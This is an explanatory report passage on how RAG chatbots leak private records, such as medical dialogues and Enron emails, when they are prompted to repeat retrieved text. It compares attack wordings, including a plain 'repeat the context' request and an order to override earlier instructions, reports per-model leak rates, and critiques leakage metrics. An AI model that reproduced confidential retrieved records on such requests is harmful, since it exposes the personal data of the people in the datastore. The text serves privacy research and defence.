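Natural hubs may also be too weak to matter much. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, embedded 100,000 financial and biomedical documents with bge-large-en-v1.5, the main model in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. Among the 1% of documents retrieved most often, a typical document was in the top ten for only 0.11% of the 5,571 test queries, or about 6 queries. That is roughly ten times the average for the collection. Definitions and overviews were no more likely to be hubs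 than randomly chosen documents, so a text doesn't become a hub by being general. An artificial hub that Pathak and Sharma built as an attack reached 21% of the queries, but a real attacker would need to add such a document to the datastore.

Embeddings can crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, which is called anisotropy. This probably explains why some models give high scores to unrelated texts. Pathak and Sharma measured anisotropy by comparing the average direction of the queries on each topic with the average direction of all queries. The mean cosine was 0.47 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.86 for bge-large-en-v1.5 and 0.96 for e5-large-v2.

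Crowding alone shouldn't determine which record comes first, since top-k retrieval depends on the order of the scores, not their size. The amount leaked doesn't consistently rise with crowding either. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the targeted test on the emails, the smaller Llama model revealed 119 details with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 80 with bge-large-en-v1.5 and 140 with e5-base-v2, a smaller relative of the e5 model above. On the dialogues, all three gave almost the same number of disease-matched excerpts, between 89 and 93. If crowding caused the leaks, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 should have leaked clearly less than the other two.

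Hubs would help explain why attacks often retrieve the same records repeatedly. In *ALDEN*'s rerun of Zeng and colleagues' method on the medical dialogues, 250 targeted messages leaked 650 chunks, but only 103 different ones. Qi, Sahu and colleagues also found that strings of random tokens kept retrieving the same records, which they attributed to how little such strings resemble natural language. But stock phrases can produce repeats without hubs, because the phrases resemble one another.

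## Why the model repeats retrieved text word for word

The model usually answers without repeating the private dialogues that a search returns. Zeng and colleagues sent 250 snippets of random web text, with no request, to the smaller Llama 2 model with the medical archive attached. Only 12 answers contained text copied from the retrieved dialogues. When each message also included a plain request to repeat the context, 96 answers did, although the search returned fewer different dialogues. The model had private dialogues in its input both times, so the request must account for most of the difference.

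### One input for the records and the request

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens. In the systems that Qi, Zhang and colleagues studied, the software puts the retrieved text first and the user's message after it. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | R(q, D), q) × p(x₂ | R(q, D), q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | R(q, D), q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

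Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, R(q, D) is again the retrieved text, and q is again the user's message. R(q, D) and q are on the same side of the bar, so Marta's phone number and the stranger's request affect the next token in the same way.

Most chat systems label the parts of the input, for example as the operator's instructions or the user's message. But the labels are tokens too, and the model treats them differently from other tokens only as far as it was trained to. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Mitchell (2025) reported in *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* that the agency thinks many developers misjudge the problem because they compare it with SQL injection, an old attack in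 which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no second channel for the data.

Even a firm boundary between instructions and retrieved text would solve only part of the problem. It would stop the model from following instructions in a malicious document, but in a similarity-based attack the instruction comes from the user, and the chatbot is supposed to do what users ask.

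The model also has no reliable way to tell which text is confidential. The operator's software put Marta's exchange in the input so that the model would use it. The stranger is allowed to see the doctor's advice but not the phone number, and nothing in the input marks that difference. An operator can add an instruction to keep personal details private, but that instruction is only more text in the input.

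### Training to follow requests

After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested how much instruction tuning adds to the risk in experiments from 2023 and 2024.

The experiment used a datastore of 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles. For each of 230 questions from an older public collection, a keyword search fetched one passage of up to 256 tokens, and the message asked the model to copy the text that came before the question. The measure of copying was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a record reads "please ring me on 555-0142 tonight" and the answer is "ring me on 555-0142". The record has six words, the answer has four, and they share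 four in order, so the score is 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised the average score by 65.76 points, to about 81. The untuned versions must therefore have averaged about 15, which is probably not much more than two unrelated English texts would score just from sharing common words.

They then gave the same task to ten tuned models:

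| Model | Parameters (billions) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 80.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 7 | 79.1 |
| SOLAR | 10.7 | 46.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13 | 83.6 |
| Vicuna | 13 | 70.5 |
| WizardLM | 13 | 74.9 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 8 × 7 | 80.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 70 | 89.6 |
| Platypus2 Instruct | 70 | 83.4 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 72 | 99.2 |

Qwen1.5 reproduced the passages almost perfectly. The developers had also trained these models to be safe, but a request to copy text rarely looks harmful, since people often ask a chatbot to repeat a paragraph.

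Larger models copied more within the Llama 2 family, but size is a poor guide across families, since the small Mistral model scored higher than the larger SOLAR, Vicuna and WizardLM. Qi, Zhang and colleagues don't explain SOLAR's low score. *ALDEN* also tested five versions of Llama 2, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The larger versions generally leaked more distinct chunks of the medical archive, but the number of personal details leaked hardly changed.

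A model also copies retrieved text more readily if it was trained on that text. When Qi, Zhang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia articles with the Harry Potter novels, the scores of the three Llama 2 models rose by 6 to 12 points, and they suspect that the novels were in the training data. A hospital's private dialogues should not be in that data, so the Wikipedia scores are a better guide to how readily a model would copy them.

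### How a model copies

Instruction tuning matters more because copying is one of the easier tasks for a language model. Researchers who study the internals of these models have worked out much of how the copying happens.

A language model contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the position where the model is predicting the next token. During training, some of them become induction heads. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

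*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes this as a two-step process. First, a head in an earlier layer adds to each token information about the one before it, so B now contains information about A. Then, when A appears again, a head in a later layer uses that information to locate B and makes the model more likely to output B next.

Marta's exchange contains the words "ring me on 555-0142". Once the model has written "ring me on" in its answer, an induction head can find what followed those words in the exchange and make the first piece of the phone number more likely to come next. That piece then helps the model find the next one. This copying doesn't depend on what the digits mean or whose they are.

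Researchers test a model's ability to copy text with random sequences, because the model can predict them only by copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models had to continue a random sequence that they had already seen once. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters did this using 13 to 15 induction heads when the sequence was 128 tokens long, but they got worse as the distance to the original grew. A phone number is also close to random, so a model can't work out its digits from grammar or general knowledge, but it can copy them exactly from the retrieved text.

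*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Switching off the strongest one weakened copying, but switching off another type of component in the same layer weakened it at least as much. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which copying declined almost linearly as researchers removed heads one by one. The ability to copy therefore seems to be spread widely through the model, so developers probably couldn't remove it by disabling a few parts.

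Induction heads continue a pattern that has already begun, but a model must also find the right passage in a long input. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) attributes this to retrieval heads, a small set of attention heads that copy a passage when a question calls for it. To identify them, researchers hide a sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask about it. According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), a head's score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that the head copies into the answer. *DySCO* (2026) puts retrieval heads at less than 5% of all heads. (The score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase.)

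Chatbots that search a datastore need the ability to copy retrieved text. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that disabling retrieval heads makes a model's answers about long texts much less accurate, while disabling other heads doesn't. A model without retrieval heads might get the doctor's advice to Marta wrong. None of these experiments traced the leak of a private record, but the model very likely uses the same heads to copy a phone number.

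The 2024 paper also reports that a chat model uses the same retrieval heads as its base model. Together with the results on instruction tuning, this suggests that the base model can already copy and that tuning teaches it to do so when a user asks.

Useful copying and harmful copying tend to increase together. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared several RAG designs on three public collections of scientific, medical and financial text. The designs whose answers followed the retrieved text more closely also leaked more of it under attack.

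### The wording of the request

Zeng and colleagues also varied the request while still filling the rest of each message with random web text. Each set of 250 messages could retrieve at most 500 dialogues.

| Kind of request | Distinct dialogues retrieved | Answers with copied text | Distinct copied excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 12 | 14 |
| Bare order to repeat | 434 | 20 | 20 |
| Polite version of the bare order | 392 | 18 | 19 |
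| Plain request that names the context | 332 | 96 | 110 |
| Order that claims to override earlier instructions | 266 | 51 | 48 |

Bare commands had little effect, probably because they don't specify what the model should repeat. With the plain request, the attacker retrieved about a quarter fewer dialogues, but the model copied text eight times as often.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that the total leak roughly equals the share of retrieved places filled with new records multiplied by the share of messages that lead to copying. The medical results fit this fairly well. Without a request, the product is 442/500 × 12/250, or about 4%, and the 14 excerpts amount to 3% of the 500 places. With the plain request, the product is 332/500 × 96/250, or about 25%, and the 110 excerpts amount to 22%. An attacker therefore gains little from a message that retrieves hundreds of dialogues if the model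 doesn't repeat them.

The order to override earlier instructions did worse on both counts. In the 2026 benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, such requests also had the lowest success rate of the four types tested, often because they triggered the model's safety training. Detailed multi-step instructions had the highest success rate. Both results make sense if the leak depends on the model following instructions as it normally does, because it can carry out a clear task more easily and is more likely to recognise an open challenge to the rules.

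The request mattered less on the Enron emails, where 30 of 250 answers contained copied text without a request and 50 did with the plain request. Zeng and colleagues don't discuss the difference. Perhaps a small model that receives two emails and a meaningless snippet sometimes reproduces an email.

The contrast was much larger in the benchmark's tests on the Chinese and Vietnamese medical archives. When the messages consisted of random tokens and an explicit command to copy, the average word overlap between the answers and the retrieved text was 61 out of 100 for the Chinese archive and 100 for the Vietnamese one. When the messages looked like ordinary requests for information, the overlap was 0.2 and 2, respectively. An answer with low overlap can still be unsafe, since a model can give away a diagnosis in its own words.

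### Tests on newer models

The early experiments used models that are now old, but *LeakDojo*, published in May 2026, includes models from as late as the end of 2025. The next table shows the results when Zhang, Dong and colleagues used Zeng and colleagues' method, which makes a plain request, on the Enron emails. They sent 200 messages and averaged the results over three versions of the RAG pipeline. A message counts as leading to copying if the answer contains, in order, more than half the words of at least one retrieved email.

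| Model | Places filled with new emails | Messages that led to copying | Product of the two | Emails leaked, as a share of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 84.5% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.3% | 31.7% | 26.4% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 85.5% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

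The search performed almost equally well in every case, so the differences come from how readily each model copies. Newer models don't reliably resist even the simplest attack. Two of the newest, from Google and OpenAI, complied with a plain request more than four times out of five.

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-235B copied in more than 97% of attempts on the same emails under another published attack, which uses a more insistent order, so their low figures don't show that they protect private text. GPT-5.1 complied with that order only 4% of the time. The two attacks also search differently, but a separate test isolated the effect of the wording. With the same search text and the same model, Qwen-3-8B, the copying rate on a collection of scientific texts ranged from 39.5% to 100% across six published wordings. An operator who tests a chatbot with a single wording could easily misjudge it.

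Zhang, Dong and colleagues also compared leakage with the models' scores on IFEval, a standard test of how well a model follows instructions. The correlation was 0.578 (p = 0.039), so instruction following accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-235B had similar scores (86 and 85), but the plain request worked 84.5% of the time on one and almost never on the other. The companies' safety training may explain some of the gap, though nobody has tested this directly.

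Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, with two small open models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When a message explicitly asked for a copy, the closed models reproduced more of the retrieved text than the open models did. Without such a request, the closed models tended to summarise, and their answers were about as close to the retrieved text as the open models' answers. Qi, Sahu and colleagues attribute the extra copying to the closed models' better instruction following. The comparison can't show that closed models are riskier in general, because the open models were also small.

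When a model complies, it usually copies nearly everything. When *LeakDojo*'s plain request succeeded on the emails, Gemini-3-flash reproduced an average of 94% of the best-copied email in unbroken runs of at least 50 tokens, and GPT-5.1 reproduced 97%. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested a stricter definition of a leak by raising the required share of a record's words from 30% to 90%. For one attack on medical texts, this lowered o4-mini's figure only from 60.6% to 60.5%. They conclude that models mostly either copy a whole chunk or refuse. This pattern is weaker for emails, where the same change cut o4-mini's figure for the plain request from 24.8% to 12.0%, so many of those leaks were partial copies.

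### Longer records

The length of a chunk affects how much of it the model repeats. Qi, Zhang and colleagues counted the characters in each answer from a small Mistral model that matched the retrieved text, and found that longer chunks led to more copying. Even with the same total amount of retrieved text, the model copied more from one chunk of 4,096 tokens than from eight chunks of 512.

They suggest that a coherent text is easier to follow from one sentence to the next. To test this, they compared chunks cut at a fixed length, often mid-sentence, with chunks that ended at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The model reproduced more of the datastore in all four settings when the chunks ended with complete sentences. When a chunk broke off mid-sentence, the model tended to invent a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk.

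This result is a reason for concern about stored dialogues, although the experiment didn't include any. A doctor-patient exchange kept whole is long and coherent, with a clear beginning and end. If an operator cuts Marta's exchange in half, the model may copy the first half and make up the rest, possibly including medical details that aren't hers.

The position of the request also affects how much the model copies. In another test with the Mistral model, the researchers retrieved 16 chunks of 128 tokens and placed the request in each of the 15 gaps in turn. The model copied most when the request was near either end of the input and least when it was in the middle. An ordinary user can't choose the position, but most RAG systems put the user's message at the end anyway.

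### More records

Published findings on k, the number of chunks retrieved for each message, appear to conflict. Zeng and colleagues concluded that a larger k adds little leakage, because the model tends to copy part of one record and ignore the others. In their targeted test on the emails, GPT-3.5-turbo revealed 200 personal details when k was 1, 224 when it was 2 and 147 when it was 4. But Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that retrieving more chunks led to more copied text. In *ALDEN*'s test on the medical archive, leaked chunks and personal details both increased as k rose from 1 to 9. *ALDEN* used a small Llama 2 model that Zeng and colleagues also tested, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict.

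Zeng and colleagues' data help reconcile these findings. In the test with random web text, they also counted near copies, meaning answers with a ROUGE-L score above 50 out of 100. As k rose from 1 to 4, the number of messages to GPT-3.5-turbo that produced a near copy fell from 125 to 89, but the number of distinct near copies rose from 121 to 240, so each successful message yielded more of them on average. The smaller Llama 2 model showed the same pattern.

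Whether leakage rises with k therefore depends partly on what the researchers count and on the attack. Counts of near copies and copied characters rise when an answer contains several records, while the count of successful messages can fall. *ALDEN*'s attack targets new topics as it proceeds, so the extra search results are more likely to contain dialogues that the attacker hasn't seen.

### Temperature

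Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The model first gives every possible next token a score z. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

A higher T makes the probabilities more equal. At 0, the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

Random sampling has little effect when one token scores far above the others, as often happens during copying. If the correct next digit of Marta's number scores 7 points above the second-ranked token, it is about 1,100 times as likely as that token to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and more than 100,000 times as likely at 0.6.

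In *LeakDojo*, one attack on the medical texts led to copying in 98% of attempts at temperature 0 and in 91.5% to 94% at higher temperatures up to 1. Zeng and colleagues found larger changes. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the number of messages containing random web text that led to copying fell from 113 to 75 on the medical dialogues but rose from 39 to 85 on the emails. They do not explain the rise, and leaks occurred at every temperature they tried.

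## How much leaks, and how it is measured

Published leak rates are easy to misread because researchers count different things and divide by different totals. A 50% leak rate may mean half of the messages, search results or records, and the same answer can count as a leak under one test but not another.

### What counts as a leak

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines verbatim leakage as the appearance of some sensitive text s from the datastore, in full, inside the answer y. Whether an answer counts as a leak therefore depends on the choice of s. If s is Marta's phone number, any answer containing the number is a leak, but if s is her whole exchange with the doctor, an answer that repeats the exchange with one word changed doesn't count.

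Besides counting personal details, Zeng and colleagues use two looser tests: whether the output copies at least 20 tokens in a row, and whether it is a near copy, with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5.

ROUGE-L balances two fractions. If the record and the answer share m words in the same order, recall is m divided by the number of words in the record, and precision is m divided by the number of words in the answer. The balanced score is

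ROUGE-L = 2m / (words in record + words in answer)

*LeakDojo*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, uses recall alone because precision falls when the model adds text of its own. A long answer that contains a whole private record could therefore get a low precision score.

### An invented leak, scored by hand

Suppose the advice site had stored only Marta's message, as she typed it: "hello doctor i am marta ilves aged 46 and i have had a itchy rash on both arms since i start new blood pressure tablets please ring me on 555-0142". To keep the arithmetic simple, each word or number counts as one token here, so the message has 30 tokens. Capitals and punctuation don't matter.

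A model that repeats this message may well change it slightly: "Hello doctor, I am Marta Ilves, aged 46, and I have had an itchy rash on both arms since I started new blood pressure tablets. Please ring me on 555-0142." Two of the 30 words have changed, so m is 28 and ROUGE-L is 56/60, or 0.93. But the changes split the matching text into runs of 12, 7 and 9 words. All are shorter than 20, so the first test detects no leak.

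Here is how that answer compares with three others:

| Answer | Longest run | ROUGE-L | Recall | Name and number revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tidied copy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Both |
| The tidied copy and 70 words of general advice | 12 | 0.43 | 0.93 | Both |
| An exact copy with "[removed]" for the name and again for the number | 23 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Neither |
| "You can reach Marta Ilves on 555-0142." | 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | Both |

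(The second row assumes that the advice adds no further matches.)

Only the answer without Marta's name and number counts as a copy under the 20-token test. The last answer doesn't count as a copy under any of the tests, although it gives a stranger all he needs to phone her. A count of personal details would catch it, but would miss the rash if it covered only names, numbers and addresses. Somebody who knows Marta could still recognise her in the redacted copy from her age, her tablets and her complaint.

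The 20-token test can also miss short records, because a twelve-word email can't contain a run of 20 tokens. It can count harmless text, such as a legal disclaimer that appears under thousands of emails.

Models tend to copy names and numbers exactly even when they change the words around them. In one of the leaked emails that Zeng and colleagues print, the model corrected a misspelling but left the phone numbers unchanged. In a leaked medical dialogue, it completed a phrase that the patient had left unfinished. This is probably because the model's general knowledge of English makes it likely to change Marta's "a itchy rash" to "an itchy rash", but gives it no reason to prefer different digits in a phone number. Small corrections can therefore lower a copying score considerably while doing almost nothing for Marta's privacy.

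### Separate scores for the search and the answer

In their 2026 benchmark, Qi, Sahu and colleagues score each stage separately because a single total doesn't show whether the search or the model prevented a leak.

The retrieval score is the number of distinct records the search returned, divided by the total number of places in the search results. In a targeted test, only records of the wanted kind count. The generation score is the average similarity between the answers and the retrieved records. The combined score is the number of distinct retrieved records that the model reproduced closely enough, divided by the same total number of places.

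The retrieval score and the combined score are easy to calculate for the untargeted medical test by Zeng and colleagues. Their 250 messages filled 500 places with 331 different dialogues, so the retrieval score is 331/500, or 66%. The smaller Llama 2 model produced 113 distinct near copies, so the combined score is 113/500, or about 23%.

The benchmark measures similarity with ROUGE-L and with the cosine similarity of embeddings, which can also detect a paraphrased leak. But embeddings represent names and digits poorly, as Deng and colleagues found for numbers, so a paraphrase with the wrong phone number could score about as well as one with the right number.

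The generation scores are also not quite comparable between attacks. When a message explicitly asks for a copy, Qi, Sahu and colleagues compare each part of the answer with the record it came from. When a message looks like an ordinary question, the answer usually blends several records, so they compare it with all the retrieved records joined into one long text. A short answer can't match much of a long text, and their formula, as written, also divides this one comparison by the number of retrieved records. Both would lower the scores for ordinary-looking questions, so the scoring may explain part of the very large gap between the two kinds of message on the Chinese and Vietnamese archives.

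The reported attack success rate has a misleading name. A message counts as a success if the search returns at least one target record and a language model judges the answer informative. In an untargeted test, every record is a target, so a helpful reply about rashes with nothing private in it would count as a success.

Attacks that use "random text" can give very different results. Zeng and colleagues used snippets from web pages, which filled 66% of the places with new medical dialogues and 90% with new emails. In the benchmark, a language model writes the random sentences, always from the same instruction. These sentences are so similar that they filled only 11.7% of the places with new records, averaged over four archives. The best of the six attacks in the benchmark reached 60.9%.

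### What random web text extracted

These are the full results of the untargeted test, in which Zeng and colleagues sent 250 snippets of web text with a request to repeat the context:

| Archive and model | Messages that led to copying | Distinct copied excerpts | Messages that led to a near copy | Distinct near copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, Llama 2 7B | 107 | 117 | 111 | 113 |
| Dialogues, Llama 2 13B | 96 | 86 | 102 | 89 |
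| Dialogues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 115 | 106 | 125 | 112 |
| Emails, Llama 2 7B | 54 | 55 | 73 | 112 |
| Emails, Llama 2 13B | 95 | 96 | 107 | 179 |
| Emails, GPT-3.5-turbo | 116 | 122 | 121 | 208 |

(For the 122 excerpts in the last row, the text of the paper gives 112. The table is probably right, since a further run with the same model, archive and number of chunks gave 123.)

Between 54 and 116 of the 250 messages (22% to 46%) led to copying. The targeted messages led to more copying in four of these six tests and less in the other two.

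For the emails, distinct near copies far outnumber the messages that produced them. Each message retrieved two emails, and a compliant model often repeated both. Near copies of emails also outnumber exact excerpts, perhaps because many emails are too short to contain a run of 20 tokens.

The differences between the models get more attention than they deserve. Zeng and colleagues ran the test on the smaller Llama model several more times as a baseline for other experiments, with the same embedding model and two chunks per message. The number of messages that led to copying ranged from 96 to 162 on the medical dialogues and from 50 to 110 on the emails. The search also returned different numbers of records in these runs, so the messages can't all have been the same. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the spread. Because results vary this much between runs, 107 against 96 is no reason to think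 that one Llama model is safer than the other.

### Half the messages, a sliver of the archive

Zeng and colleagues write in their introduction that the models output exact or very similar records at rates "near 50%". This is a share of the messages sent to the models. The share of the archive that leaked was several hundred times smaller.

The experiment in the first row of the table yields four different percentages, depending on what is counted. Its 117 excerpts came from 107 of 250 messages, or 43%. They amount to 23% of the 500 places in the search results, 35% of the 331 dialogues that the search returned, and about 0.06% of the roughly 200,000 dialogues in the archive.

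The last one could never have been large. An attacker who sends N messages to a system that retrieves k chunks at a time can obtain at most this share of a datastore with |D| chunks:

largest possible share = N × k / |D|

If each message retrieves two chunks, each holding one dialogue, an attacker who sends 250 messages can extract at most 500 of 200,000 dialogues, or 0.25%. Even if every search returned two new dialogues and the model copied both, the attacker would need 100,000 messages to extract the whole archive.

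The limit on how much an attack can retrieve varies widely between studies. According to the comparison by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, one earlier study used a sample of 1,000 medical dialogues and retrieved 20 at a time. Fifty messages could, in principle, retrieve that entire datastore. An attack that obtained most of such a small archive might be no better than one that obtained 0.06% of a large archive.

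The collection that leaks more by one kind of percentage can leak far less by the other. Zhang, Dong and colleagues used the method of Zeng and colleagues on 5,183 scientific texts and on a version of the Enron archive with 577,401 emails. Their standard setup returns five records for each of 200 messages, which makes 1,000 places. With Gemini-3-flash, the leaked records amounted to 37% of the places for the scientific texts and 72% for the emails. The attack therefore obtained roughly 370 scientific texts, or 7% of that collection, and roughly 720 emails, or 0.12% of the archive.

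Later attacks come closer to the limit. *ALDEN* reports 594 distinct leaked chunks from 250 untargeted messages to the smaller Llama 2 model with the medical archive. Each message retrieved three chunks, so the attack could have leaked at most 750, and it leaked 79% of them. With GPT-4 it leaked 688, or 92%. If each chunk was one dialogue, 594 is about 0.3% of the archive. In the same paper, a rerun of Zeng and colleagues' method leaked 125 distinct chunks, close to their own result.

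*ALDEN* reports 1,182 leaked chunks for the smaller Llama model, counting repeats, but 250 searches that return three chunks each can supply only 750. The paper doesn't say how a chunk could count more than once per search. Its count of distinct chunks is possible, but would be easier to trust if the paper explained the larger figure.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues ran one attack for up to 6,000 messages. It had covered 30% of the collection after 500 messages, 47% after 1,000, 63% after 2,000 and 84% after 6,000. The last thousand messages added only 1.5 percentage points, because by then most searches returned records the attacker already had. They don't name the collection, but the test they describe alongside it used 3,633 medical documents. With five records per search, 6,000 messages could reach at most 5% of their Enron archive.

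A large archive therefore protects most of the people in it from any one attacker, at least for a while. It protects patients with rare diseases less, and the usual measures don't reflect this. An attacker who obtained all 20 dialogues about one such disease would have only 0.01% of the archive.

### What the test data can show

Researchers can't reasonably publish attacks on the records of living patients, so they build datastores from text that is already public. About 20 of the 72 papers reviewed by Bodea and colleagues used Natural Questions, which contains questions with answers from Wikipedia and no private records. The Enron emails and the medical dialogues are much closer to private records, but anyone can download them.

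The test with the Harry Potter novels suggested that models copy text more readily when it was in their training data. The Enron emails have been public for more than two decades and are part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, so tests on them could overstate how much a model would copy from a hospital's own archive. The effect was modest for the novels, but its size for emails is unknown.

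The emails are also a poor guide to how many phone numbers would leak from support chats in 2026, because they contain many signatures and forwarded headers, whereas a support chat system may keep the customer's number in a separate database.

Most of the detailed measurements were made on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which few operators would choose today. *LeakDojo* is the main exception, though even the newest models it tested are about a year old. Its results differed so much between models that the average for older models does not reliably predict how much any particular new model will leak.

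The researchers attack systems they have built themselves, which have no staff watching for strange messages and usually no limit on how many messages one account may send. The experiments show that leaks happen with ordinary components and ordinary messages, but they can't provide the leak rate for a particular hospital or company. To measure that, the organization would have to test its own system with its own model and, preferably, invented records.

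### Retrieved or memorised?

Suppose a chatbot that retrieves from the Enron email archive outputs a former employee's phone number. If the model was trained on the Pile, which also contains Enron emails, it may have memorised the number. In that case, deleting the email from the datastore would not remove the copy in the model.

An obvious check is to send the same message with the datastore disconnected. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for question-answering tests, measuring how often the model is right with no documents and then with the right documents. If the model already does well with none, the test is a poor measure of retrieval. According to the paper, this problem gets worse as test sets age.

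For memorised text the comparison is harder to interpret, because the datastore also changes what the model reproduces from its training data. GPT-Neo reproduced 245 email addresses on its own, but only 2 when Zeng and colleagues attached a datastore of medical dialogues or Wikipedia articles. When they instead instructed it to avoid sensitive content, it reproduced 252.

Some of that drop has nothing to do with retrieval. Putting random characters in front of the message lowered the count to 62, three quarters of the way from 245 to 2. But in the other test, where the model received the first 100 tokens of a training example, random text made almost no difference. The two results are compatible if almost anything can disturb a short cue such as "my phone number is", which is much weaker than 100 tokens of the original text.

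Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile. They then computed the probability of the next 32 tokens with nothing else in the input, with a related document in front, and with an unrelated document in front. The added document changed this probability less when the opening was longer.

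Overall, added documents suppressed more memorised passages than they brought out. But many passages stayed extractable whatever came before them, and some became extractable only when a document was added. Most of these changes were in passages close to the cut-off. The cut-off is generous, since a passage counts if its 32 tokens have an average probability of about 61%, which makes the probability of producing all of them roughly one in nine million. Satvaty and colleagues are therefore measuring what a very persistent attacker might get, and their results don't contradict the fall from 245 to 2. But the results do mean that the check with the datastore disconnected can give the wrong answer, because a phone number that appears only when the datastore is attached may still have come from the model's memory.

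A more reliable check is to compare the answer with the chunks that the search returned for that message. A total alone would mislead, because it combines text from the datastore with text from the model's training data. When Zeng and colleagues attached a datastore of unrelated emails to GPT-Neo, it output 82 phone numbers, compared with 27 on its own, but only 17 of the 82 came from its training data and the other 65 came from the datastore.

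### Longer conversations

All these tests use single messages, each in a new conversation. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) studied conversations of ten turns in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*. Their test system, CRELT, measures leaks from the training data only, so its datastore holds Wikipedia articles. They checked that the datastore contains none of the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers in the Enron archive. The models were GPT-J-6B and two sizes of Pythia, all trained on the Pile.

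The simulated attacker opens with the first words of a real Enron email and continues with stock phrases about contact details. A detail counts as a leak only if it appears in the reply, matches a real Enron detail exactly, has not appeared in an earlier reply, and is absent from everything the model received at that turn. Suppose the attacker's first message includes Tom Reyes's email address, and the model repeats it. Later the model gives a colleague's address twice and a new phone number once. A simple count would give four matches, but only the colleague's address and the phone number are leaks, and each counts once.

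In the main experiment, this rule excluded between 29% and 53% of all matches, depending on the model, because they were already in the input. Nearly all of them were addresses from the attacker's opening message. Without the rule, the study would have counted them as memorised. The rule is reversed for datastore leaks, where a detail counts because it was in the retrieved text. Both kinds of study therefore need a record of the input to distinguish memorised details from datastore leaks.

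The next table shows the average number of leaked details per conversation. With a full history, the model receives all earlier turns along with each new message, and with a cleared history it receives only the new message.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, full history | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
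| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced leaks from the training data by 74% to 83% when the conversation history was cleared, which agrees with the earlier single-message results. With the full history, which most chatbots keep, the reduction was only 26% to 38%. In a system with retrieval, keeping the history led to 3.6 to 4.9 times as many leaks as clearing it. A single earlier turn was enough to raise leaks to the full-history level or slightly above it, so shortening the history would have helped very little.

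Khaderi and colleagues also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. The random passages produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction with the history cleared, and 47% to 78% with the full history, though the second estimate is noisy. The relevance of the retrieved text therefore seems to matter little. Retrieved text protects the training data mainly by taking up room in the input, so operators shouldn't treat it as a privacy feature.

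A match can also be a lucky guess. Many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com, so a model can build a real address from a name in its input. With retrieval and a full history, 42% to 54% of the counted addresses could have arisen this way. When Khaderi and colleagues excluded every address the model could have built from visible words, keeping the history still multiplied the leaks by 3.6 to 4.4. Phone numbers are harder to guess. A guesser who always had the first six digits right would produce a real number in 4% to 7% of attempts, while the models did so in 21% to 41%.

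Across the main experiment, only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses that the models produced were real Enron addresses, and only 21% to 40% of the new phone numbers were real. An attacker would not know which ones were real. Text copied from a datastore is more dangerous in this respect, because a phone number usually appears with the corresponding name and complaint.

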